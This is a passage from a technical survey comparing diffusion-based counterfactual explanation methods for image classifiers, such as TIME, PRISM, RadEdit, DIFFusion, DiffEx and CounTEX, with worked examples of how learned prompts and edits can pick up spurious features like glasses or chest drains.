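Wallace and colleagues edit a photograph by inverting it under one caption and denoising it under another, for example to change a dog's breed. Jeanneret and colleagues do the same with their learned prompts, but found many photographs hard to change. They therefore replaced the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with the prompt for the source class, the label that the classifier gives the original photograph. During denoising, the noise prediction becomes

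$$\hat\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{target}} - w\,\epsilon_{\text{source}}.$$

This negative guidance moves the image towards the target class and away from the source class, and a larger $w$ strengthens both effects. During inversion, the two prompts swap places.

Suppose that at one position the model predicts noise of 0.30 with the source prompt and 0.32 with the target prompt, and $w = 4$. Inversion then uses 5 × 0.30 − 4 × 0.32 = 0.22, and denoising uses 5 × 0.32 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.40. The gap of 0.18 is nine times the difference of 0.02 between the predictions. In general, for the same latent, the gap is $(1+2w)$ times that difference. Where the two predictions are equal, there is no gap, so features that both tokens represent equally tend to stay unchanged.

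With an empty prompt instead of the negative one, the gap would be only $(1+w)$ times the difference, or five times for $w = 4$. Negative guidance therefore strengthens the edit and also changes its reference point. The table compares the two versions on the smile task, using 1,000 validation portraits from CelebA HQ. Face similarity is the average cosine similarity between a face-recognition network's embeddings of the original and edited faces.

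| Prompt with the negative weight | $w$ | Multiple of the difference | Flip rate | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4 | 5 | 75.9% | 0.775 |
| Source class | 3 | 7 | 87.1% | 0.723 |
| Source class | 4 | 9 | 92.9% | 0.673 |
| Source class | 5 | 11 | 95.0% | 0.631 |

Jeanneret and colleagues credit negative guidance with the rise from 75.9% to 92.9%. But the flip rate rises and the similarity falls smoothly as the multiple grows, whichever prompt has the negative weight, so much of the gain may come from a stronger edit. Running the empty prompt with $w = 8$, which also gives a multiple of nine, would be a fairer comparison.

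The other main setting is the depth of inversion, the number of steps out of 50 that TIME runs towards noise before it starts denoising. A deeper inversion allows larger features to change. With $w = 4$, the flip rate was 41.0% at depth 25, 74.0% at depth 30 and 92.9% at depth 35, while face similarity fell from 0.857 to 0.771 and then 0.673. Jeanneret and colleagues recommend that users who want as few changes as possible start with low values of both settings and raise $w$ before the depth.

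The context token also has less effect than its ablation suggests. Replacing it with a generic description lowered the flip rate from 92.9% to 73.9% but raised face similarity from 0.673 to 0.748. With the token and a depth of 30, TIME reached a flip rate of 74.0% and a similarity of 0.771. At nearly the same flip rate, the token therefore keeps the edits slightly closer to the original and saves five steps in each direction.

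Using three embeddings per token instead of one similarly raised the flip rate from 88.1% to 92.9% and lowered the similarity from 0.718 to 0.673. Gal and colleagues had found that a single embedding reproduced objects about as well as several and was easier to edit.

### Results on portraits

The main comparison uses the CelebA HQ test set, with a DenseNet-121 as the target classifier. DiME and ACE both use the classifier's gradient. DiME, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022), adds 60 steps of noise to a photograph and then denoises it under the classifier's guidance. It generates a clean image for the classifier at every step, which adds up to about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model per explanation. The clean images are essential. In a small test on smiles, applying the classifier directly to the noisy images flipped 19.7% of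 the labels, compared with 97.9% for DiME.

"Same person" in the table is the share of edited images that a face-recognition network matches to their originals. "Attributes changed" is the average number of facial attributes, such as glasses or a beard, that another network labels differently after the edit.

| Task | Method | FID | Same person | Face similarity | Attributes changed | COUT | Flip rate |
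|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | DiME | 18.1 | 96.7% | 0.673 | 2.63 | 0.65 | 97.0% |
| | ACE ℓ1 | 3.2 | 100% | 0.894 | 1.56 | 0.55 | 95.0% |
| | ACE ℓ2 | 6.9 | 100% | 0.844 | 1.87 | 0.59 | 95.0% |
| | TIME | 11.0 | 96.6% | 0.790 | 2.97 | 0.63 | 97.1% |
| Age | DiME | 18.7 | 95.0% | 0.660 | 2.10 | 0.56 | 97.0% |
| | ACE ℓ1 | 5.3 | 99.6% | 0.809 | 1.53 | 0.40 | 95.0% |
| | ACE ℓ2 | 16.4 | 99.6% | 0.774 | 1.92 | 0.53 | 95.0% |
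| | TIME | 20.9 | 79.3% | 0.628 | 4.19 | 0.31 | 89.9% |

TIME is competitive on smiles with methods that have much more information about the classifier, but it does clearly worse on age. About one in five of its age edits no longer match the original person, and more than four attributes change on average. Some change in identity may be unavoidable when a face ages by decades, but DiME's edits still match the original person in 95% of cases.

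TIME's flip rates include retries. For smiles, Jeanneret and colleagues start with a depth of 25 and $w = 3$, then try up to three stronger settings if the label doesn't change. The first setting flipped 30.1% of the validation portraits, so most successful edits probably needed at least one retry. DiME similarly tries up to three weights for the classifier's gradient.

TIME takes 45 seconds to make a counterfactual at depth 35, compared with 62 seconds for ACE and 163 for DiME. If the 45 seconds cover one attempt and the time is proportional to the depth, a smile edit that needs all four attempts takes about 160 seconds, roughly as long as DiME. Once the tokens are learned, however, making an edit requires no gradients and fits on a single small graphics card.

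### Driving scenes

TIME does much worse on BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes. The target classifier there decides whether a car should move forward or stop.

| Method | FID | S3 | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 7.9 | 0.946 | 0.24 | 90.5% |
| ACE ℓ1 | 1.0 | 0.997 | 0.75 | 99.9% |
| TIME | 51.5 | 0.765 | 0.15 | 81.8% |

TIME alters most of the scene. In one example, red lights disappear and motion blur appears as the label changes from "stop" to "forward". In others, TIME adds objects in front of the car to produce "stop". Jeanneret and colleagues consider these changes useful for debugging, and argue that ACE's edits, which mostly change small details such as the lights, are too restricted to reveal other features. But if the road, the buildings and the lights all change together, a user can't tell which change affected the prediction.

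How TIME learns its tokens may contribute to this. A red light covers only a few pixels, so representing it lowers the reconstruction loss only slightly. If scenes labelled "stop" also tend to show crossings and slower traffic, representing those larger features lowers the loss more. The classifier's gradient, by contrast, can locate the light however small it is.

### What the token learns from a prediction

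Jeanneret and colleagues describe the class token as a way to transfer the classifier's knowledge into Stable Diffusion. They expect it to represent the cues behind the classifier's decision, such as a zebra's stripes. But the token is trained on everything that photographs with the same prediction have in common, and the classifier may ignore much of that.

Suppose an age classifier uses only wrinkles. (The real DenseNet-121 also responds somewhat to glasses, as Schrodi and colleagues found.) It labels 500 training portraits "old" and 500 "young":

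| Prediction | Wrinkles | Glasses | No glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | all 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Young | none | 50 | 450 |

Adding glasses to any of these faces would not change its label. But 60% of the training portraits for the "old" token show glasses, compared with 10% for "young", so training can lower the loss for "old" by making its token represent glasses. The difference between the two tokens therefore includes glasses as well as wrinkles.

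The effect is probably strongest at high noise levels. At depth 35, on Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, the noise has about three times the weight of the photograph. Glasses frames may still be recognisable in such an image when fine wrinkles are not. Among the 1,000 portraits, 86% of the people with glasses are labelled "old", compared with 31% of those without, so a move towards "old" at this stage is also a move towards glasses. Once the wrinkles are visible, glasses add no information about the prediction and a perfect model would stop favouring them, but the edit may already have drawn the frames by then.

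The finished image shows an older face with wrinkles and glasses. The classifier labels it "old" because of the wrinkles, so the edit counts as a success, but a user could easily conclude that the classifier relies on glasses.

Bender and colleagues' October 2026 paper gives a faithfulness criterion that describes this failure. The change in the image must point in the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive, with a cosine close to 1. If the edit changes wrinkles and glasses by equal amounts and only wrinkles matter to the classifier, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. An edited image can fail this test even if it is realistic and keeps its new label after small disturbances.

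Apart from randomness in training, TIME would learn the same tokens from two classifiers that use different features but agree on every training photograph. If a classifier labels all its training photographs correctly, TIME could learn the tokens from the dataset's labels without running the classifier. The classifier's predictions add information only where they differ from the labels. For example, if the classifier mistakes many young people with glasses for old people, their portraits join the "old" group and strengthen its link with glasses, so the link reflects the classifier's behaviour.

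The published scores don't show how much of this happens in practice. TIME's COUT for age is the lowest in the portrait comparison, which is consistent with many of the changed pixels being irrelevant to the classifier. Correlation Difference, a measure introduced with DiME, is less helpful. It compares how attributes change together in the edits with how they occur together in the dataset's labels. Jeanneret and colleagues designed it so that methods wouldn't lose points for revealing real correlations. But a method that adds glasses whenever it makes a face older can score well because age and glasses go together in the data, even if the classifier ignores glasses.

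TIME needs no labels, so a user could remedy this by training on portraits in which glasses are equally common on wrinkled and smooth faces. Both tokens would then represent glasses to about the same extent. This works only for features that the user already suspects.

### Explaining a classifier from its predictions alone

TIME can explain a classifier whose weights and gradients are secret, or one that has no gradients at all. Jeanneret and colleagues see this as useful for medical data, because gradients can leak information about the training images. TIME's edits are also unlikely to be adversarial, because the classifier doesn't guide the individual changes. When the label flips, at least one of the visible changes probably matters to the classifier, but the flip alone doesn't show which one.

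Further predictions can help with that. In the example, a user could restore the original pixels around the eyes and run the classifier again. If the label remains "old", the glasses weren't necessary for the change.

However, TIME as published learns from the classifier's complete set of training images as well as its predictions. People who can use a classifier only through an online service will rarely have these images. Jeanneret and colleagues don't test TIME with a substitute set.

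*Global Counterfactual Directions* instead uses a diffusion autoencoder to make thousands of small variations of a single photograph, records the classifier's score for each, and trains a small network to predict these scores. The network's gradient gives an edit direction that also works on other photographs. In the example, adding only glasses wouldn't change the score, so the direction should mostly leave glasses out, unless the autoencoder links them to wrinkles. The method needs numerical scores, whereas TIME can work with labels alone.

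On CelebA HQ, this method scored better than TIME on six of eight measures for both smile and age, and it flipped 97.5% of the smile labels and 96.0% of the age labels. One of the six measures is sFID, which the two papers calculate with different splits of the data. The same study also trained TIME on 20,000 images from the lower-resolution CelebA dataset, where TIME flipped 89.9% of the smile labels and 84.3% of the age labels, compared with 97.2% and 96.0% for this method. However, TIME ran with its default settings and might have improved with tuning.

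Another approach is to learn a prompt from the classifier's response to generated images. *Diffexplainer* (2024) searches for a text embedding that generates images with a high classifier output for the chosen class. This objective would neither favor nor remove glasses that don't affect the classifier. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for actual words to complete the phrase "A picture of a", so a person can read the resulting prompt. Both methods look for images that represent a class in general, while TIME edits a given photograph.

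### Learned tokens compared with class names

Jeanneret and colleagues replace the context token with ordinary words in one experiment, but they don't compare their learned class tokens with plain class names. On the same portrait tasks, LDCE-txt, which uses ordinary words, flipped fewer labels than TIME for smiles and more for age. But LDCE-txt, unlike TIME, also uses the classifier's gradient, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the words.

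Two studies outside counterfactual explanation make the comparison more directly. *LiteEmbed* (2026) used textual inversion to learn a token for each of 80 Indian dishes, then had CLIP classify photographs using either the tokens or the dishes' names. CLIP was 44.2% accurate with the names and 34.9% accurate with the tokens, so a token that helps to draw a dish may be worse than the dish's name at distinguishing it from other dishes. However, the names were consistently better only with more than about 13 dishes, and TIME's portrait tasks have just two classes.

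Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, learned a token for each of ImageNet's thousand classes from its training photographs. They used the tokens to generate test images for a ResNet-50, including plates in different surroundings:

| Prompt | Accuracy on the generated plates |
|---|---|
| Learned token | 90% |
| Learned token, in the grass | 75% |
| Learned token, empty plate | 6% |
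| Class name "plate", in the grass | 2% |

Missing food was the main cause of the classifier's errors on images of plates in grass generated from the class name alone, although those images make the grass appear to be a severe problem. Stable Diffusion usually generates empty plates, while ImageNet's plates usually hold food, which the learned token reproduces. The classifier's low accuracy on empty plates shows the effect of the missing food, and Vendrow and colleagues confirmed it with real photographs of plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass.

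The token would have included food even if the ResNet-50 had ignored it, because the training photographs contain food. Only the separate test with empty plates showed that the classifier depends on food. A similar test for TIME would run the same inversion and guidance with ordinary class names, with tokens learned from the dataset's labels, and with tokens learned from the classifier's predictions. Any advantage of the prediction-based tokens over the label-based ones would have to come from the classifier.

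## PRISM and DIFFusion: classes that general text encoders do not know

TIME learns new words but leaves the denoising network unchanged, so it can only use what Stable Diffusion can already generate. That may not be enough for X-rays, because general diffusion models may do worse on biomedical images than on everyday ones, according to the LDCE preprint. PRISM deals with this by training Stable Diffusion on captioned X-rays, and DIFFusion by specifying a class with example images instead of words. Neither method uses a target classifier to steer the edit, so their images show how two groups of pictures differ, not why a classifier chose a label.

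### What Stable Diffusion draws for "pleural effusion"

A pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 could generate an image of one. They generated 50 images from the prompt "a photo of a lung xray" and 50 from "a photo of a lung xray with visible pleural effusion", then scored all 100 with a DenseNet-121 trained on real X-rays. A random image from the effusion prompt scored higher than a random image from the other prompt 51% of the time (an AUC of 0.51), so the extra words made almost no difference that the classifier could detect.

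They then trained the denoising network on five normal X-rays and five with effusions, and mixed in images generated by the model to limit forgetting. The AUC rose to 0.98, compared with 0.74 for textual inversion, which TIME also uses. The training took about 15 minutes on one graphics card, but the resulting images varied little.

The denoising network seems to be a bigger problem than the text encoder. For each of 700 radiology reports, Chambon and colleagues found the ten reports with the most similar embeddings and counted how many shared its diagnostic label. For effusions, the share was 68% with CLIP, 72% with the best radiology encoder and 46% with a simple count of shared words. CLIP can evidently group reports about effusions, although a full report contains more information than a two-word class name. Without further training, Stable Diffusion mostly cannot translate those embeddings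 into the appearance of an X-ray.

### How training changes the meaning of a word

*PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) trained the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CheXpert, a public collection of over 200,000 chest X-rays. CheXpert has no captions in the form the training needed, so *PRISM* used the dataset's yes-or-no labels to create captions such as "chest x-ray of a patient showing pleural effusion, cardiomegaly". (Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.) About 62,500 of the training images had the effusion label and 78,200 had the label "Support Devices", which covers pacemakers, tubes and wires.

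To edit an X-ray, PRISM inverts it and denoises it under a changed caption, such as "chest x-ray of the patient with no finding". It uses the same settings for every task and produces images 512 pixels wide.

Kumar and colleagues left the text encoder unchanged, so "effusion" has the same embedding before and after training, but the denoising network learns to respond to that embedding differently. As with TIME's learned tokens, "effusion" comes to represent whatever appears more often in X-rays labelled as showing effusion than in the others. This includes the fluid, but can also include a tube inserted to drain it.

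PRISM's edits to one X-ray show how specific these associations can be. When Kumar and colleagues removed cardiomegaly, the tubes and electrode stickers stayed but the pacemaker disappeared, even though CheXpert has no label for pacemakers. Removing an effusion instead left the pacemaker in place.

The captions offer a likely explanation. They already state whether a device is present, so the network has little reason to link "cardiomegaly" with devices in general, but it can still link the word with a particular kind of device. Suppose that 40% of the X-rays captioned "cardiomegaly, support devices" show a pacemaker, against 10% of those captioned only "support devices". Deleting "cardiomegaly" from the caption then lowers the odds of a pacemaker from 2:3 to 1:9, a factor of six. (These percentages are invented.)

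In a follow-up, *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in another collection, MIMIC-CXR. However, they changed the prompt from "Chest X-ray with cardiomegaly and support devices" to "Chest X-ray with no cardiomegaly", which also removed the mention of devices. This omission probably isn't the whole cause, because the other devices stayed in the image, but keeping the phrase would have made a cleaner test. In the same study, changing a patient's age also changed the effusion. Kumar and colleagues see such side effects both as a way to discover properties of a dataset that its labels omit and as a warning about biased edits.

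Training on labels also limits what the words can express. CheXpert's labels don't grade severity, so no training caption contained "severe", although PRISM's test prompts include "severe pleural effusion". Any effect of that word must come from Stable Diffusion's earlier training. Radiologists' reports provide more detail. *RoentGen* (Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2022) trained Stable Diffusion on X-rays paired with report summaries, and prompts could then control an effusion's size and which side of the chest it appeared on. Results were best when the text encoder was trained too, which changes the embedding of "effusion".

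### Testing a classifier with edited X-rays

Kumar and colleagues used an EfficientNet to check PRISM's edits, but did not use its gradient or predictions to make them. In the main test, they used PRISM to remove medical devices and compared it with GANterfactual, an older method that uses a classifier to guide its edits.

| Method | Average pixel change | Average change in the classifier's output |
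|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual | 0.091 | 0.781 |
| PRISM | 0.031 | 0.845 |

The values in the second column are hard to compare because they come from different classifiers, an AlexNet for GANterfactual and the EfficientNet for PRISM. Kumar and colleagues also discarded PRISM edits whose change in CLIP's image embedding did not match the change in the caption well enough, and they don't report how many they discarded.

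Adding PRISM's images to the EfficientNet's training data raised its accuracy from 80% to 88% on effusions and by one to three percentage points on the other three labels. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness. But the test X-rays came from the same collection, so a classifier that relies on devices could also do well on them. A test on patients with a drain and no effusion would be more convincing.

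Kumar and colleagues criticize earlier methods for depending on a biased classifier. In their opening example, the classifier associates effusion with a medical device. The classifier-guided edit leaves the diseased area unchanged, but the classifier labels the result healthy. PRISM changes the diseased area and keeps the pacemaker. PRISM's image is the better picture of a patient without an effusion, but a user learns more about the classifier from the other edit, because the classifier evidently can label an image healthy while the fluid is still there. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves PRISM out of its comparison of explanation methods because PRISM relies on conditioning beyond the target classifier.

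An edit made without the classifier can still be used to test it. In some X-rays, for instance, the EfficientNet still detected devices after PRISM had removed them. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to infer devices from the effusion, though traces of the devices could also explain the result.

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) developed this kind of test more fully. They studied pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and makes it collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, and only 1% of the images in the CANDID-PTX collection show a drain without a pneumothorax. A classifier can therefore do well by detecting drains, and a diffusion model can learn the same association. When Pérez-García and colleagues prompted their diffusion model for a normal X-ray, it removed the drain along with the pneumothorax,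 which made the image useless for testing the classifier.

They use two masks. The prompt applies only inside an "edit" mask around the pneumothorax, and a "keep" mask restores the drain after every denoising step. The rest of the image can change slightly so that no visible border appears. This produced more than 600 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, compared with 16 in the real test set. A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX was 93.3% accurate on real images but 17.9% on the edited ones.

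Bad edits could have caused this drop, so Pérez-García and colleagues also tested a classifier trained to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, which suggests that most edits worked. The evidence about the first classifier is its response to a known change, not the appearance of the edited image. But someone has to suspect the drain beforehand and outline it, and the masks can't separate overlapping features.

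### Example images in place of a name

In some fields, even experts have difficulty putting the difference between two categories into words. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, therefore specify a category with labelled example images. Their generator, from the Kandinsky family, takes a CLIP image embedding as its condition instead of a text embedding. For a photograph $x$, DIFFusion changes this embedding to

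$$\hat c = E(x) + \omega\,\bigl(\bar e_{\text{target}} - \bar e_{\text{source}}\bigr),$$

where $E$ is CLIP's image encoder and each $\bar e$ is the average embedding of one category's examples. The strength $\omega$ was 1 for dogs and cats and 2 for all other datasets.

To preserve the layout, DIFFusion first computes noisy versions of the photograph and records the noise needed to get from each version to the next. It then reuses this noise with the new embedding. Skipping more of the early, noisiest steps keeps the result closer to the original.

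The difference between the averages includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. In the invented age dataset from the discussion of TIME, only the "old" faces have wrinkles, and glasses are 50 percentage points more common among them. If CLIP's embeddings add up linearly, the difference contains the wrinkle direction at full strength and the glasses direction at half strength. With $\omega = 2$, the edit would add glasses at full strength.

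Chiquier and colleagues found this problem with two grasses, squirreltail and Canada wild rye. Squirreltail grows in drier places, and the edits changed the background more than the plant. They treat this as both a limitation and a way to reveal a dataset's biases. Edits from dachshunds to corgis mostly changed the dog, even though the two breeds had different backgrounds in the training images.

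### Names, learned tokens and examples compared

Chiquier and colleagues compared DIFFusion with edits by Stable Diffusion, which received either the class names or tokens learned by textual inversion. They made ten edits of different strengths for each image and looked for the weakest one that flipped the label. The labels came from three networks trained on each dataset. The direction of an edit depends only on the examples, so the networks determined only how strong it had to be.

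Each cell below gives the flip rate, then LPIPS, which measures visible change (lower is better). Kiki and Bouba are categories of spiky and rounded shapes. Drusen are small deposits that appear as bumps in a cross-section of the retina. MAD and SANE are two regimes in simulations of gas falling into a black hole. "Tuned" means that Chiquier and colleagues adapted the generator to the dataset with LoRA.

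| Categories | Class names | Learned tokens | DIFFusion, not tuned | DIFFusion, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog – cat | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.21 | 100%, 0.25 | 100%, 0.25 |
| Smile – no smile | 100%, 0.10 | 100%, 0.18 | 100%, 0.12 | 100%, 0.12 |
| Kiki – Bouba | 68%, 0.34 | 97%, 0.33 | 98%, 0.20 | 98%, 0.18 |
| Drusen – normal retina | 39%, 0.27 | 89%, 0.33 | 52%, 0.45 | 98%, 0.22 |
| MAD – SANE | 73%, 0.12 | 50%, 0.05 | 98%, 0.12 | 100%, 0.08 |
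| Monarch – viceroy butterfly | 86%, 0.33 | 100%, 0.29 | 31%, 0.34 | 100%, 0.22 |

For dogs, cats and smiles, prompts with plain names flipped every label with less visible change than DIFFusion, so collecting examples for these categories brings no benefit.

DIFFusion's advantage on the butterflies comes from tuning the generator rather than from replacing words with examples. Without tuning, it flipped only 31% of them, far fewer than were flipped using the names. On the black holes, DIFFusion flipped 98% without tuning, compared with 73% using the names. This is better evidence for examples, although the two methods use different generators. Tuning Stable Diffusion on captioned butterflies and retinas would have provided a fairer test of the names.

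TIME flipped 95% of the dog and cat images but only 13% of the butterfly images. Chiquier and colleagues gave it the datasets' labels instead of a classifier's predictions, so TIME wasn't explaining a classifier here either.

### Teaching people to see the difference

The human study tested whether people could learn the categories from the edits. Three groups of ten students, none of whom knew the categories, studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 images. One group saw only labelled examples. The other two spent one minute on examples and two on transitions from original to edited images. One of these two groups saw edits made with DIFFusion, and the other saw edits made with learned tokens, the best baseline. Both saw only edits that had flipped the label.

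| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Examples and learned-token edits | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| Examples and DIFFusion edits | 90.8% | 87.8% |

DIFFusion's advantage over labelled examples was statistically significant for both black holes (p = 0.016) and butterflies (p = 0.004), despite the small groups. The learned-token edits had also flipped the classifiers' labels but made no significant difference, so a flipped label was a poor predictor of whether an edit would teach people anything.

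This test is more demanding than DiG-IN's user study, which asked volunteers only for their impressions of the images. But it measures how well people learn the categories, not how well they understand a classifier. A similar test of classifier explanations would have the students predict the classifier's labels for new images, including its mistakes.

### What replaces the convenience of a prompt

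LDCE-txt is attractive because a user only has to type a name. For unfamiliar classes, the alternatives require much more:

| Method | What specifies the class | Images needed | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDCE-txt | A name | Only the image to edit | None |
| PRISM | Label names in captions | A large labelled collection | Denoising network |
| RadEdit | Report text or label names | 487,680 X-rays, plus masks for the edits | Denoising network |
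| DIFFusion | Average image embeddings | About 50 labelled images per class | LoRA for some datasets |

On most datasets, adding examples beyond 50 did not further reduce the visible change. The 50 examples don't include any additional images used for tuning.

Public collections can supply chest X-rays for training, but a model trained on one hospital's images may not suit another's. Pérez-García and colleagues edited X-rays from collections their model had not seen. Without masks, the model changed the contrast and field of view, and in one case added parts of a face and arms. *Latent Drifting in Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Medical Image Synthesis* (Yeganeh, Farshad and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction, usable with any fine-tuning method, for the mismatch between general and medical images.

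Before doing any of this, a user could repeat the first test by Chambon and colleagues by generating 50 images with the class name and 50 without it. If a classifier that works on real images can't distinguish the two sets, the name probably isn't usable as a target prompt. Even if it can, the user still needs to check for extra changes, such as a missing drain.

A medically trained generator could also replace the general one in LDCE, and a target classifier would again drive the edit. If both the generator and the classifier associated pneumothorax with drains, the consensus filter would tend to keep the classifier's gradient for the drain. A disappearing drain would then be evidence about the classifier, whereas in an edit by prompt alone it may only reflect the generator's training data. Neither the LDCE paper nor the PRISM paper tests this combination.

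## DiffEx, FiRe and CLEAR: explanations without a target-class prompt

DIFFusion replaces the name of the target class with example images, which still describe the class to the generator. Other methods can omit this description because the target classifier already has an output for the class. DiffEx uses text prompts that name attributes, such as a beard or a collar, instead of the target class. A diffusion model edits each attribute into photographs, and the change in the classifier's score shows how much the attribute matters. MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR use no text and rely on the classifier's gradient to determine what to change and where.

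### DiffEx: ranking a list of attributes

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, in *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025), begin by giving a vision-language model a few images from a domain such as birds, along with instructions and examples of the output they want. The model returns a hierarchy of attributes that runs from coarse to fine, for instance from "beak" to "beak shape" to "hooked". Stable Diffusion XL, controlled by an editing tool called LEDITS++, then edits an attribute $s$ into $N$ photographs. If $C(x,y)$ is the classifier's score for class $y$ and $g(x_i,s)$ is the edited version of photograph $x_i$, the influence of the attribute is

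$$I(s) = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(g(x_i,s),y) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(x_i,y)\right|.$$

For example, if adding glasses lowers the average score for "young" from 0.90 to 0.60, glasses have an influence of 0.30.

Testing every combination would take too long, since 100 attributes already form 4,950 pairs. DiffEx therefore uses a beam search. It scores the coarse groups, keeps a fixed number of the best ones above a threshold, and expands only those. It then keeps the finer candidates that have more influence than their parents.

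The formula can miss attributes that work in both directions. Suppose an attribute raises the score by 0.3 in half of the photographs and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half. The two averages are then equal and the influence is zero, although the attribute affects every photograph. Averaging the absolute change per photograph would avoid this. The threshold can also exclude attributes that have a large effect only in combination. Kazimi and colleagues found that lip colour and eye make-up each barely changed an age classifier's score, but together shifted it strongly towards "young". A strict threshold could discard both before the search combined them.

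DiffEx was tested on classifiers for faces, leaf diseases, retinal diseases, birds, wild cats, pets, fashion, places and food. Many of the top attributes belong to the class, such as stripes for wild cats, but others look like shortcuts. Adding a collar made the pet classifier more likely to predict "dog", perhaps because more dogs than cats wore collars in its training photographs. Glasses lowered the score for "young", which matches what Schrodi and colleagues found in another age classifier.

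DiffEx in effect automates the glasses check by Schrodi and colleagues, so side effects of the edits can distort its results too. In a user study, Kazimi and colleagues asked participants how well the edits preserved other attributes. The average rating was 3.2 for both birds and faces, presumably out of five, so unwanted changes seem fairly common.

Another comparison, using the bird classifier, tested whether people could identify the relevant attribute from each method's output. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM. StylEx trains a generative adversarial network for each classifier and relies on people to name the features it finds. Grad-CAM highlights important image regions, so it is poorly suited to distinguishing a beak's colour from its shape. Like DiG-IN's user study, this one measures how easily people can interpret the edits, not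 whether the classifier uses the attribute.

### What the attribute list gains and loses

DiffEx does not require a name for the target class that a diffusion model understands. A user could test whether erect ears raise a classifier's "papillon" score without prompting Stable Diffusion for a papillon and getting a butterfly instead of a dog. The class can also be hard to draw, such as "diseased retina", because $y$ only selects one of the classifier's outputs.

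The image generator must still be able to draw each attribute from its name. DiffEx lists "subretinal haemorrhage" among the important attributes for retinal scans. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not draw a pleural effusion without further training, and its successor may have similar trouble with some signs of eye disease. Low influence can therefore mean that the classifier ignores the attribute or that the edit failed. Someone who knows what the attribute looks like has to inspect the edited images to tell which.

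More basically, DiffEx can't find an attribute that is missing from the list. Kazimi and colleagues report the top ten attributes for each of six domains, compared with three to eight for StylEx, and present this as broader coverage. But DiffEx's top ten for wild cats leave out the black tear mark on a cheetah's face, which is one of StylEx's three, and its top ten for leaves leave out the halos around the spots, which StylEx also found. These features may have ranked lower in DiffEx, or the vision-language model may never have suggested them.

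The portraits with copyright tags that Bender and colleagues used would be a hard case. A model asked for facial attributes would probably list beards and glasses. It might add the tag if it detected one in the few images it received, but it could easily miss a rarer or fainter mark. A method that follows the classifier's gradient doesn't need anyone to suggest the tag, provided that its generator can draw or remove one.

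### CounTEX and DeX: testing concepts without making a picture

*Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) introduces CounTEX, a method that generates no images. CounTEX represents a concept as a direction in CLIP's embedding space. For "striped", the direction is the text embedding of "a photo of striped object" minus that of "a photo of object". One small network maps the classifier's internal representation of a photograph into CLIP's space, and another maps it back. Between these two steps, CounTEX adds a weighted sum of concept directions to the representation, adjusting the weights until the classifier chooses the target class.

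CounTEX uses the weights as its explanation. For example, to change "polar bear" into "grizzly bear", it mainly adds "brown" and subtracts "white". It specifies the target class only as one of the classifier's outputs.

One classifier mistook a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros, and according to CounTEX's weights, adding water and removing the field would correct the error. Kim and colleagues used a text-guided image editor to replace the background with water, and the classifier then gave the correct answer. They also found that most of the training photographs of rhinoceroses showed fields, while those of hippopotamuses often showed water. The edited photograph is much better evidence than the weights alone because it tests the prediction on the classifier's actual input.

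The main quantitative test of CounTEX is weaker. It checks whether CounTEX ranks the target class's attributes above those of the original class, using tables of each animal species' attributes. CounTEX scored between 0.73 and 0.81, where random ranking gives 0.5, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for an earlier method that learns concepts from images. But the tables don't show which attributes the classifier uses. If the classifier doesn't use ear shape, a correct explanation gives ear shape a weight near zero and scores lower as a result.

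*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) applies a similar idea to a subjective label. Its method, DeX, explains why a classifier labels a photograph as too private to share. A target prompt would be hard to write for this task because "a photo of a public image" specifies almost no visual content for a diffusion model to generate.

DeX has a vision-language model describe the photograph and a language model reduce the description to tags. It then tries every combination of up to three tags, so ten tags would give 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 combinations. For each one, it subtracts the corresponding text direction from the image's embedding and checks whether the label changes from "private" to "public". It then selects up to three explanations that differ from one another and balance the classifier's confidence in "public" against closeness to the original embedding.

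On two collections of photographs, DeX found at least one successful combination for 99.4% and 92% of the correctly classified private images. Baia and Cavallaro also reimplemented CounTEX, which changed every label but often used more than 50 concepts. Only 35% and 15% of CounTEX's three most important concepts were present in the photograph, compared with 75% to 77% of DeX's tags. This difference largely results from how the methods choose concepts, since DeX takes its tags from a description of the photograph while CounTEX uses a fixed list.

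Subtracting a concept from an embedding can change it drastically. DeX scales each concept direction to length one. If the image embedding also has length one and is orthogonal to that direction, their difference has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, to the original. Baia and Cavallaro report an average similarity of about 0.64, an angle of 50 degrees. It is unclear whether any real photograph has such an embedding, and there is no edited picture to inspect.

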